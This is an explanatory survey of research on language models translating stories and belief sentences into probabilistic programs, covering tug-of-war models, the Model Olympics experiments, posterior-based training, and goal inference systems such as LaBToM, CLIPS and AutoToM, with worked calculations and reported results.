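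The task was easier than it sounds because the explanation came in the order the program needed and stated explicitly that a lazy player contributes half of their strength. The medical example also helped because it stores whether a person has a cough but redraws whether they cough during a particular visit to the doctor, and a comment explains why. Tug-of-war likewise needs to distinguish being lazy in general from slacking in one match.

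Wong and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely spell out a model so explicitly in everyday language. Wong's doctoral thesis, *From Words to Worlds* (2024), addresses this problem with a model that learns from general statements, including ones that presuppose the background knowledge without stating it.

The explanation specified only that strength levels "vary widely", so Codex had to choose both the average and the spread. Such choices can matter a great deal, although Wong and colleagues treat the differences in parameters between the two versions as superficial. A sample definition in their discussion gives strength a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With the original mean of 50, a slacking player beats a random opponent who makes a full effort about 13% of the time. With a mean of 100 and the same spread, this falls to about 1.3%, because halving a player's strength now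 outweighs almost any difference between players. The threshold for "pretty strong" would also stop working, since 98% of players would be above 60. Anyone who edits the prior therefore has to recheck the numbers in the condition statements.

### Families, physical scenes and plans

Three other demonstrations follow the same pattern. In the first, a Church program generates random family trees of up to three generations. Given that Charlie has two children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild, Dana, and that Blake has two kids, the program gives a probability of over 80% that Blake is Dana's parent. Adding "Dana is an only child" reduces this to zero, although the prompt contained no definition of "only child". In the second, which covers physical scenes, the program calls a graphics engine to draw mugs and bowls on a table, or simulates what happens when someone pushes a red ball towards a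 blue one. In the third, the program includes a planner that weighs how much a person likes each restaurant against the effort of walking or cycling there. The program can also infer causes from actions, so a pizza lover's route is evidence about whether the pizza place is open.

Wong and colleagues describe their examples as "illustrative and pedagogical". They did not count errors over a fixed set of test sentences, so the examples show that a language model can do this kind of translation, but not how often it gets it right. They do show one mistranslation, in which Codex's first attempt at "uncle" accepted any sibling of a parent and left out the husband of an aunt. They fixed it by giving the definition in English and having Codex translate that.

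### Later tests of the translation

Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, used the same tug-of-war program to test the numbers for vague words. They took sentences about an athlete called Jack, such as "Jack is very strong", and paired each with eleven programs of the form

(condition (> (strength 'jack) θ)),

where θ was 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The probability that Codex assigned to each program showed how it would spread its bets over the possible thresholds. For comparison, they recruited 60 people, half for each of two experiments, and asked them to mark the threshold on a slider.

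For sentences about strength without a negation, Codex's distribution was significantly closer to people's than chance would predict. When the sentence contained a negation, such as "not weak", this was true only half of the time. Lipkin and colleagues then tested "weak" and "not strong" with programs that required a strength below θ. Codex matched people only on the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength". For the other sentences, it tended to set the threshold too high, so too many players would have counted as weak. It did better with comparisons, giving human-like answers for phrases such as "very strong for a beginner" when the program specified a different average for each league.

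This test is narrower than translation in practice. Lipkin and colleagues left only one number in the program open and fixed everything else, including whether strength had to be above or below that number. They also used people's answers to the other sentences to adjust how sharply Codex's probabilities were concentrated. Codex is long out of date, so its trouble with negation is weak evidence about current models, but the method would work on any model that reports the probabilities of its outputs.

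More recently, *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, interpret "some." Kou and colleagues asked whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Most listeners would say yes. They kept each model unchanged and varied only how much reasoning it wrote before answering.

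Of 40 openly available models, 30 read "some", "or" or both more literally when they reasoned more. The share of "not all" answers to the "some" questions fell by 51 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, and by 21 points for GPT-5 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings. But the share rose by 9 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Qwen3-8B, a short stretch of reasoning raised the share by 37 points, and longer reasoning then pushed it below its starting level. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that tests of "some" and "all" alone may overestimate how well models handle implied meanings, because the strength of such implications varies between word pairs.

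Kou and colleagues tested interpretation, not translation into code. If the effect carries over to translation, the same sentence could yield different programs depending on how long the translator reasons. In the earlier example of Jane and the three matches, translating "some" as "at least one" leaves a probability of 1/3 that she played in all of them, while "at least one but not all" rules this out. The literal translation is right if the program then models the speaker's choice of words. Otherwise, the implied meaning is lost unless the translator adds it.

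Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, describes a further test, run with Cedegao Zhang, Wong and Grand, that compared final answers instead of individual words. A language model translated descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table into simulation programs, which then predicted whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table. Averaged over a few translations and a few simulations of each, the predictions matched people's judgments almost as well as those of an earlier model that worked from pictures. This is encouraging for the method as a whole, but agreement with people doesn't guarantee that each program matched its text, partly because averaging can hide individual mistranslations.

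### Should language models translate or reason?

Tenenbaum, also an author of the 2023 paper, argues that language models should only translate and leave the reasoning to probabilistic programs. Infants and mice form expectations about the physical world without language, so he concludes that reasoning doesn't have to come from language. A model that only translates could also be much smaller and need less data. He thinks the AI industry is wrong to make the language model do the reasoning and attach other software as tools.

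He also points to the uneven abilities of large models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on a very hard high-school mathematics contest in December 2025, but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. Newer models have since superseded GPT-5.2, and its uneven results are weak evidence about them. Tenenbaum himself calls further scaling a bet worth pursuing.

Those who favour scaling expect larger language models to learn the reasoning themselves. Written language is full of the conclusions that people draw about games, families and illnesses, and a model that predicts such text has to predict those conclusions. Memorised phrases won't be enough for situations the model has never seen, so training should reward it for learning the reasoning behind the conclusions. The most ambitious version of this argument, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the writer Gwern Branwen, is that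 a good enough predictor of language would have to build an internal model of all human cognition.

The tug-of-war demonstration gives this view some support. Choosing 60 for "pretty strong" required an understanding of the game and of what speakers usually mean, and Codex made that choice before Church ran. Wong and colleagues accept that the boundary between translation and inference can move. They propose training neural networks on the results of probabilistic inference, so that a network could sometimes answer directly. A model that worked directly from the story could also use the remark about teamwork, which the translation had to drop, and it would not have to run thousands of simulations for an improbable story.

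Wong and colleagues reply that a language model might learn to reason well, but its design would not guarantee consistent answers. In Church, the probabilities that Gabe beats Josh and that Josh beats Gabe come from the same simulated tournaments, so they always add up to 100%. Church guarantees this consistency only after a remark has been translated into a program. If two wordings of the same remark are translated into thresholds of 60 and 65, Church will compute different answers.

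The demonstrations support a more limited division of labour than Tenenbaum proposes. A separate program can work out what four matches imply about Gabe, because that step needs no further knowledge of language. But deciding which variables matter and what "several" means requires judgment about the situation, so a small translator would probably not be enough outside domains where people have already supplied a world model. Tenenbaum acknowledges that in every domain where his field has accurate models of human reasoning, scientists wrote at least part of the code.

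If larger models do learn to reason reliably, the argument for translation will depend less on getting better answers and more on being able to check the program.

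## Writing a new model for each situation: the Model Olympics experiments

The tug-of-war world model had no variable for an energy drink or a pulled muscle, so Codex could not have translated a remark about either. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that writes a new world model after reading each story. In this design, which they call a Model Synthesis Architecture, a language model must choose the variables as well as write the code. They propose the architecture as a hypothesis about how people think, so they tested it against people's judgments.

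### Choosing the relevant variables

Given a task τ, such as predicting a canoe race from a few earlier results, an ideal reasoner would compute P(A | τ, K), where A is the answers and K is everything the reasoner knows. This is intractable, and most of the effort would be wasted, because very little of what anyone knows is relevant to a particular race. But it is hard to specify in advance which parts are relevant. Injuries, weather, new oars or a quarrel between teammates could each matter in one race and not in the next. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this difficulty the frame problem.

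The architecture replaces the ideal calculation with two approximations:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | M).

K′ is the small part of K that seems relevant, and M is a program that expresses it. The first approximation fails if K′ omits something important, such as an injury. The second fails if the program includes the injury but gets its effect wrong. Inference happens entirely within M, so it cannot correct either mistake.

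In principle, the system should choose the program with the highest usefulness, Φ(M, τ), which could weigh the expected accuracy of the program's answers against the computation they require. However, nobody can compute the ideal answers, so nobody can measure how far a program's answers are from them. Wong and colleagues therefore build the program in stages, using simpler scores along the way.

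### From story to program in five stages

A task consists of a background description, observations and questions. In one story, Kay beats Avery in the first tug-of-war match but strains a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on.

The first stage, parsing, translates the observations into condition statements and the questions into queries. With shortened function names, one translation of the sentence about Kay is

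```
condition(pulledMuscle({athlete: 'kay', match: 1}) &&
          beat({team1: ['kay'], team2: ['avery'], match: 1}))
```

Neither "pulledMuscle" nor "beat" is defined yet. The world model is written after the translation and has to define every function the translation uses, whereas in the 2023 system it came first and limited what a translation could express.

In the second stage, the language model describes the relevant background knowledge in ordinary English. For Kay's story, it wrote that athletes rarely pull a muscle, that doing so weakens them in later matches, and that stronger athletes probably try harder. The third stage condenses this description into a dependency graph, a list of the variables and what each depends on. An athlete's effective pull, for example, depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries. Wong and colleagues included the graph because they found that the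 finished programs followed the description more accurately with it.

The fourth stage writes the world model in WebPPL. Abridged, the part about Kay's shoulder looks like this:

```
var pulledMuscle = mem(function({athlete, match}) {
  return flip(0.05) })

var pull = mem(function({athlete, match}) {
  var injured = anyPreviousTimeInclusive(function(m) {
    return pulledMuscle({athlete: athlete, match: m}) }, match)
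  var base = strength({athlete: athlete}) * (injured ? 0.7 : 1)
  return base * effort({athlete: athlete, match: match}) / 100 })
```

An athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of their normal strength, though neither number appears in the story.

The fifth stage runs the program by rejection sampling. Kay pulls a muscle in the first match in only one run out of 20, and beats Avery in at most about half of those runs. So at most about one run in 40 passes, which illustrates why the researchers collected fewer samples for stories with unusual events.

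The first four stages can each produce several candidates. The system passes on only the one with the highest score and discards the rest.

| Stage | Scoring rule | Candidates in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | A language model rates the translation | 1 |
| Background description and dependency graph | A language model rates the two together | 8 |
| WebPPL program | Pass if the program compiles and inference returns a result, otherwise fail | 1 |
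| Inference | None | – |

There was only one parse, so the first scoring rule had no effect and the only real selection was among the eight descriptions. Llama-3.1-70B both wrote and rated these descriptions, and it may have overlooked the same things in both steps. No stage compares the finished program with the story or the description, so a program that misstates both still passes if it runs.

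### Three experiments with sports stories

The Model Olympics experiments use short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Athletes in each sport have a fixed strength and a second quality that changes from match to match, which is effort in tug-of-war and canoe racing and shooting accuracy in biathlon. The stories follow 16 patterns of results. In one, Peyton loses three tug-of-war matches in a row, each time with a different partner. Avery, Blake and Casey play in the same matches, but only Peyton is on the losing side every time. In others, an athlete who usually wins has one surprising loss.

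Each story came with eight questions: three about athletes' strength, three about their effort or accuracy in a particular match, and two about future matches. Participants answered by clicking five times on a scale from 0 to 100, so someone torn between two possibilities could put some clicks on each. Using related questions about the same athletes also helped show whether the answers were consistent with each other.

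| Experiment | What the story tells the reader | Stories | Participants | Samples per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How each quality varies and how the qualities combine | 18 | 78 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Only which qualities matter | 18 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail written by another person | 9 | 20 | 500 |

The new details in experiment 3 came from another 20 people, who played sports commentators and tried to write something that would change a prediction. Wong and colleagues kept nine of their 81 comments. They excluded comments longer than one sentence and comments by anyone whose own prediction had not moved in the requested direction. From the rest, they chose comments that gave one fact or event about one athlete, such as having taken an energy drink. A remark that it was raining did not qualify. So the experiment tested the system on variables that did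 not come from its designers, but only on fairly simple ones.

For each story, the researchers simulated ten participants, each with one newly written program. They did not average over several programs within a participant, although a real person might consider more than one model of the situation. When the language model wrote a tug-of-war program, its prompt contained worked examples from the other sports but none from tug-of-war. One of those examples was a canoe-racing program, in which strength and effort combine in nearly the same way.

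Wong and colleagues compared the system with three alternatives. The first was a set of models they had written by hand, one for each sport. In the other two, Llama-3.1-70B answered without a program, either directly or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). They could not use the handwritten models in experiment 3 because those models had no variables for the commentators' details.

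### How closely the answers matched people's

The first measure of agreement, R², is the square of the correlation between people's average answer to each question and the model's. It equals 1 if the two sets of averages form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, even if the model's answers are all 20 points too high.

The second measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares the whole spread of answers. The researchers sorted the answers into ten equal ranges and calculated how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. Suppose half of people's answers to a question fall in the twenties and half in the seventies, while the model's are split between the forties and the fifties. Both averages are about 50, so R² would not reflect the difference. Each of the model's answers has to move two ranges to match people's answers, so the Wasserstein distance is 2.

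To set a standard for both measures, Wong and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the halves. In all three experiments, the programs' correlations with people generally fell within the range of correlations between the halves. By the Wasserstein measure, too, the programs were about as close to people as people were to one another. This standard is less demanding than it may seem, because the human answers were noisy and the ranges were wide.

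A later paper, *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), reports an overall R² of 0.769 between the synthesized programs' average answers and people's on sports stories. The programs' answers therefore accounted for about three quarters of the variation in people's average answers from question to question.

The two versions of Llama without a program generally matched people less well, but the gap depended on the sport. It was wider for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, although the two sports work almost identically. Wong and colleagues point out that Llama's training data may have included published tug-of-war puzzles but could not have included their canoe races. There was no clear gap in biathlon, perhaps because the participants did not know the sport well. The gap was largest in experiment 3.

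Surprising results seem to explain part of the difference. In one canoe-racing story, athlete A's teams repeatedly beat athlete C's and then lose once. Participants still judged C to be weaker than average. Llama, with or without chain of thought, rated C as particularly strong and expected C's team to win the next race. In a program with a variable for effort, a bad day can explain the single loss, so most of the earlier evidence still counts. Wong and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, based on a few examples.

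People clustered their clicks around a few values, while the programs' distributions were consistently smoother and more uncertain. Llama's answers were also clustered, but often around the wrong values.

Wong and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was released in 2024, and did not test any reasoning models, so the results do not show that current language models need a program for this kind of question. They expect reasoning models to be better both at answering the questions directly and at writing programs, and they leave open which improvement would be larger.

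### Mistakes in programs that run

When Wong and colleagues read the generated code, they found that it did not always match the description written two stages earlier. For example, a description said that the team with the higher average rowing speed wins, but some programs left out the average. A program that adds up the speeds instead still picks the right winner when both canoes have two rowers, as they did in the first two experiments, but it can pick the wrong one when one rower races against two. A program could therefore fit people's answers in those two experiments well and still contain this error.

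A more serious problem in experiment 3 was that the programs often failed to carry a pulled muscle over to later matches. Suppose strengths follow the distribution from the 2023 tug-of-war model, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone makes a full effort. Kay has just beaten Avery and now faces an unknown opponent. If the program ignores Kay's injury, Kay wins with probability 0.67. If the injury reduces Kay's pull to 70% from the second match on, the probability falls to 0.38. The faulty program runs normally but makes Kay the favourite when Kay is likely to lose.

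The researchers solved this by supplying a library of functions for "before", "during" and "after", along with an example of their use. The language model had struggled to build these functions itself, but it could then apply them to new stories. Experiment 3 therefore succeeded partly because people had noticed that the functions were missing.

Even the paper's program for Kay's story seems to contain a small discrepancy. The comment says that an injury weakens an athlete if it happened in a previous match, but the helper function's name ends in "inclusive", which suggests that it also counts the current match. Kay would then have beaten Avery at only 70% strength, which makes Kay look stronger. In the simplified case above, this raises the probability that Kay wins the next match from 0.38 to 0.41. A reader can spot the discrepancy by comparing the comment with the code, and can also see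 that it matters little.

Another of their examples concerns Quinn, who is new to canoe racing. The description says that an inexperienced racer makes less effort and is "probably less strong". The code defines an inexperienced racer as someone whose effort and strength are both below certain thresholds:

```
var inexperienced = function({athlete}) {
  return effort({athlete: athlete}) < effortThreshold &&
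         strength({athlete: athlete}) < strengthThreshold }
```

The program omits the word "probably". Given that Quinn is inexperienced, it assigns zero probability to him being a strong beginner.

Other doubtful lines translate the description faithfully, and the problem is the description. In one canoe-racing program, a racer makes a low effort with probability 0.05 if strong, 0.8 if weak and 0.2 otherwise. The story mentions no such link. Suppose a strong racer loses 90% of the time after a low effort and 10% of the time otherwise. After a loss, the probability that this racer made a low effort is

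0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

If the program had used 0.2 for everyone, the result would have been 0.69. So whether the program treats the loss as an off day depends on a number that the language model supplied.

The programs were also too similar to one another. Wong and colleagues report that the R² between the system's answers in experiments 1 and 2 was at least 0.99 for questions about strength and between 0.76 and 0.98 for the others. Both experiments used the same patterns of results, but the stories in experiment 2 left readers to work out how the qualities vary and combine, which should have produced a wider range of programs. People's answers changed more between the experiments, especially for canoe racing. The language model tended to rearrange the example programs in its prompt, so ten simulated participants gave fewer than ten independent interpretations of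 a story.

A stricter final check would catch some of these mistakes. The system in *RefineStat* (2025) generates new priors or likelihoods when a program fails statistical reliability tests, but these tests don't compare the program with a sentence. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses a more direct check, which is whether a program produces a known answer. A language model receives a person's wrong answer to an abstract puzzle from the ARC benchmark and writes a program for the rule the person may have followed. Filtering 93,855 sampled programs left 8,246 distinct ones that explained an error. Kay's story doesn't come with an answer to check against, so somebody has to judge whether the program fits the text.

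### Calling a language model from inside the program

The Model Synthesis Architecture uses the language model only before inference begins. *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (Lew, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a language model inside the probabilistic program. Wong and colleagues mention building blocks like this, learned from experience, as a possible extension of their system.

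To see the difference, imagine that a program about Kay contained the line

```
var reason = completeText("Kay lost the second match because")
```

Each run would draw a reason with the probability that the language model assigns to it. The programmer would not have to list injuries, tiredness and bad luck in advance, and unusual reasons would turn up occasionally. This is another way to deal with the frame problem, since the program can consider causes that nobody wrote a variable for.

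A reader learns very little from a line that calls a language model. In the synthesized program, anyone can see that an injury has a probability of 0.05 and reduces strength to 70%. With a call to a language model, the corresponding numbers are inside the network, and a reader can estimate them only by sampling many completions. Inference also takes more computation. If one run in 40 agrees with the observations, collecting 1,000 accepted runs by rejection sampling requires about 40,000 calls to the language model.

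### Training a language model on program posteriors

Zhang and colleagues use probabilistic programs only during training. Their method, Program-based Posterior Training, uses programs like those of the Model Synthesis Architecture to produce practice questions with answers, then trains a language model to give these answers without a program.

To generate the data, a language model first invents a scenario with four questions, following a pattern such as "wins all but one match". It then works out the relevant variables and writes a program in Pyro, a probabilistic programming language based on Python. Finally, an inference algorithm computes the posterior for each question. The dataset contains 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions, divided almost evenly between sports, healthcare and a general category that includes a watchmaking contest.

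The training target is the whole posterior. All answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, and each whole number is a single token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. If the program assigns probability p_k to the number k, and the language model assigns it q_k, training minimises

L = −Σ p_k log q_k.

This loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the posterior is 0.7 for one number and 0.3 for another. A language model that reproduces these probabilities has a loss of 0.61, while one that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. So training penalises overconfidence even when the model's most probable answer is right.

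Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. Before training, Llama put much of its probability on uneven, arbitrary values such as multiples of ten. Afterwards, its distributions looked more like the programs' posteriors, even on patterns of results not seen in training. On the sports stories with human answers, its R² with those answers rose from 0.509 to 0.775. This is nearly the same as the 0.769 achieved by the synthesized programs, which were written by Llama-3.1-70B, a model about nine times as large.

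Training on sports scenarios alone also brought the model's answers closer to the programs' posteriors in healthcare scenarios, but the two sets of scenarios came from the same pipeline and had the same structure. Independent benchmarks are a better test of transfer. On OpenEstimate, a benchmark for estimating real-world quantities, Llama's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Calibration improved much more, with the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy falling from 0.281 to 0.112. Temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts a model's confidence with a single number for each dataset, reduced the same gap to 0.100 without any new training. The two methods together reduced it to 0.069, so the training improved calibration beyond what rescaling alone achieved.

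The comparison with larger models needs more caution. Zhang and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, did worse on their scenarios than Llama-3-8B did even before training. But they measured error as the distance from the posterior of a program written by a language model. If that program assumes a weak link between winning and strength, a model that assumes a stronger link is counted as wrong, though the story may support either. The agreement with human answers does not have this problem, although people can be wrong too.

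Mistakes in the programs also become part of the training data. In one printed scenario, a chat between pickleball coaches, Tariq and Leo have lost narrowly to Sarah and Maya in strong wind, in their third doubles match of a hot day. One question is how probable it is that Tariq and Leo would win a rematch comfortably the next morning, in calm and cool weather. The program's answer is 0. A comfortable win may be unlikely, but it is possible given the story. One possible cause is a mix-up of scales, because in the "who would win" questions a low number means that the first team will probably win. Zhang and colleagues compared some of their programs with published ones from the Model Synthesis Architecture and found close agreement. They acknowledge that their method depends on programs that represent the scenarios faithfully, and recommend stronger automatic checks and human audits.

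When the trained model answers a question about Kay, it returns a number or a distribution over numbers. A user cannot check whether it took the injury into account, or change 0.7 to 0.5 and rerun the calculation. Someone could ask a language model to write a program for the same story, but that program would only be an explanation after the fact.

Auditors can only test the trained model from the outside. Zhang and colleagues edited one story seven times, changing a result or swapping two players so that an athlete called Jamal looked stronger in each version. The trained model's estimate of his strength rose throughout, while the untrained model's levelled off towards the end. Such a test can reveal an inconsistency but not the assumption behind it. An auditor can read a sample of the programs used in training beforehand, but nobody can trace a particular answer from the trained model back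 to a line in one of them.

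## Sentences about what other people believe and want

"She thinks the key might be in box 2" describes a belief, so it can be true even if the box is empty. A listener has to judge whether it is true from what she does. To handle such sentences, the world model must include a theory of how beliefs and goals lead to actions.

### Inferring a goal from a few steps

The usual theory is that people act roughly rationally, choosing actions that bring them closer to their goals at low cost. Inverse planning applies this theory in reverse. An observer considers how probable the observed actions would be under each possible goal and uses Bayes' rule:

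P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · P(a_T | s_T, g).

Here g is the goal, a_t the action at step t and s_t the situation at that step. "Roughly rationally" also has an exact form:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · Q_g(s, a)).

Q_g(s, a) is the total cost of reaching g if the agent starts with action a. The parameter β controls how reliably the agent picks actions with low Q_g. At β = 0, every action is equally probable, and at high values the agent almost always takes the action with the lowest Q_g.

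Suppose someone stands in a corridor with a gem at each end, wants one of the gems, and loses 1 unit of utility with each step. A step the wrong way lowers their total utility by 2, because they also have to step back. With β = 1, they step the right way with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If both gems are equally likely goals, seeing one step to the left raises the probability that they want the left gem from 0.5 to 0.88, and seeing a second raises it to 0.98.

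If the agent lacks information, its actions depend on what it believes, so the model replaces s with the agent's belief b. The observer then has to infer goals and beliefs together. Someone who walks to box 2, opens it and leaves when it is empty probably wanted a key and expected to find one there.

### How a belief sentence becomes a formula

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaBToM, a model that interprets sentences about a player in a maze game. The player wants one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each door needs a key of the same colour, and some keys are hidden in boxes.

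A language model translates "The player thinks there might be a key in box 2" into

believes(player, might(exists(key(K), inside(K, box2)))).

Fixed definitions then turn this formula into a comparison:

Pr(player, "there is a key in box 2") ≥ 0.20.

Pr is the probability that the player, not the observer, gives to the statement. Each word has its own threshold:

| Word | The player's probability must be at least |
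|---|---|
| could, might | 0.20 |
| may | 0.30 |
| likely | 0.70 |
| believes | 0.75 |
| should | 0.80 |
| must, certain | 0.95 |

In "believes it might", the threshold for "might" replaces the one for "believes". In this model, someone knows something if they believe it and it is true.

These thresholds are the same for every sentence, whereas Codex generated a new number each time it translated a phrase like "pretty strong". Ying and colleagues started from published studies of how people use the words, then adjusted the thresholds to fit their participants' ratings. Of the thresholds in the table, only the one for "likely" changed, from 0.60 to 0.70.

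The thresholds are less precise than they look for sentences about initial beliefs. To keep inference manageable, the model builds each possible initial belief from three equal units of probability, so the player's initial probability for any statement is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. "Likely", "believes" and "must" therefore all require a probability of 1, while "might" and "may" both require at least 1/3.

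The observer doesn't know what the player believes, so the model includes every belief that could explain the player's moves. The numbers below are made up to show the calculation.

| Player's probability that the key is in box 2 | Observer's probability before any moves | After some moves towards box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

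"She thinks the key might be in box 2" is true in the last three rows, so its probability is now 0.90. With "must" instead of "might", the sentence is true only in the last row and has a probability of 0.40.

However, the "might" sentence already had a probability of 0.75 before she moved. Ying and colleagues assume that people ignore this starting probability and begin at 50–50 for every sentence, so that a rating reflects only the evidence. The same moves then give ratings of 0.75 for "might" and 0.67 for "must". The "must" rating is above 0.5 because her moves made that sentence more probable. With hand-checked translations, this assumption raised the model's correlation with people's ratings from 0.78 to 0.81.

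### Translating into words or into inequalities

The translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with 36 example translations in its prompt. The system restricted its output to formulas allowed by the formal language's grammar. It translated 91% of the 125 test sentences correctly or into a reasonable equivalent. Without the grammar restriction, this fell to 69%, largely because of syntax errors.

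Ying and colleagues also had the model write the probability comparisons directly. These can express the same content, but accuracy fell to 42% even with a grammar. In one case, the model translated "The player believes that box 3 is empty" into a formula that also requires box 3 to be empty. The formula is grammatical, but it represents knowledge rather than belief. The model translated more accurately into a formal language with its own terms for "believes" and "might", which should also be easier for a reader to compare with the English.

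One of the researchers' own examples in the printed prompt contains the same kind of slip, where the translation of a sentence about a blue key refers to a red one.

### How well the model matched people's ratings

Ying and colleagues showed animations of the game to 42 people, who wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and at the end. Another 198 people rated how likely some of these sentences were at several points in the animations. The study used 20 mazes, with ten sentences for each.

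| Model | Correlation with average ratings |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| LaBToM with a player who heads straight for the gem and does not plan to fetch keys | 0.40 |
| LaBToM with a player who already knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, with its best prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its best prompt | 0.23 |

The version in which the player knows everything comes from the researchers' earlier model, in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). Such a player would never look for a key in the wrong box, so this version can't explain many of the moves well.

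In one maze, the player first walks away from box 3, and both people and the full model lean towards "The player believes that box 3 is empty". The player then finds box 2 empty and turns back towards box 3. Confidence in the sentence falls, but confidence that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty falls less, because the player may have changed their mind or may only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

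The comparison favours LaBToM somewhat, because the researchers fitted its thresholds and β to the same ratings they used to test it. But with the worst-fitting thresholds they could find, the correlation was still 0.71. In another test, LaBToM scored about 70% of the sentences higher in the maze they described than in a similar maze with different moves, and many of the other sentences were plausible in both.

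LaBToM did worst on claims about what the player initially knew, with a correlation of only 0.31. When the player walked confidently to box 3 before anyone had opened it, people tended to say that the player did not know what was inside. LaBToM counts a confident, correct guess as knowledge, while people seem to require a reason, such as having seen the key. The mistake is in the one-line definition of "knows" rather than in the translation, so a reader can find and correct it.

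### Which red key?

A listener who can infer goals can also be more helpful. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant for a two-player version of the maze game. When the human partner says "Can you pass me the red key?" and there are several red keys, the assistant has to work out which one to fetch.

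CLIPS is a probabilistic program in which the human chooses a goal g, makes a plan π for both players, follows it, and sometimes mentions a few of its steps. The assistant reasons backwards from the words and the human's moves:

P(g, π | words, moves) ∝ P(g) · P(π | g) · P(words | π) · P(moves | π).

In most of the systems described so far, a language model turns a sentence into code. Here it estimates how probable the words would be for each command c that the speaker might have had in mind, such as "hand over key 2". The program then adds up the possibilities:

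P(words | π) = Σ P(words | c) · P(c | π).

CLIPS therefore never has to commit to one translation, and any ambiguity in the request remains in the posterior.

Suppose there are four gems, A through D. The request fits plans for A and B eight times as well as plans for C and D, and the human's moves fit plans for B and C six times as well as plans for A and D. The probability of B is 0.44 based on the request alone, 0.43 based on the moves alone, and 0.76 based on both.

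CLIPS infers the human's goal only from the human's words and moves, not from the assistant's own past behaviour. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far would conclude that the human wants something that requires no help. CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible. In one problem, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS chooses the door that leads to both of the likely gems.

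Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 problems in a simulated household. In one household problem, the human puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that the human wants three of each. For the maze problems, 100 people did the same task.

| Method | Probability given to the true goal, maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
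| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V, an early model that accepts images | 0.29 | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | – |

A perfect score was impossible because some goals were indistinguishable. In the maze, 97% of the help that CLIPS selected was correct, compared with 83% for the participants. Assistants that took the instruction literally needed about 1.5 times as many steps to reach the goal. The comparison with GPT-4V is less informative because GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each animation.

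### Building the agent model automatically

In both systems, people specified the possible goals and how the environment works. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) criticises Bayesian methods for depending on such hand-written lists, which limit their use with open-ended instructions.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model to build the agent model for each question. It extracts the observable facts from a story, proposes a minimal set of mental variables, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. Ordinary Bayesian inference then combines these estimates. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds a variable, such as a goal, or includes an earlier moment in the story. It scores a model M by

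U = −H − α|M|,

where H is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the answer, |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the cost of each.

In one story, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her noticing, and she starts arranging a bouquet. The system has to judge whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, and it returns 0.50. The entropy of a 50–50 answer is 0.693, and the variables add a penalty of 0.04, so the score is −0.733. This is below the required −0.693, so the system adds her action and her goal. Her use of the roses can now count as evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

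This score is higher when the model is more confident, whether or not its answer is correct. If the first model had given the wrong answer a probability of 0.9, its score would have been about −0.37, and the system would have stopped there.

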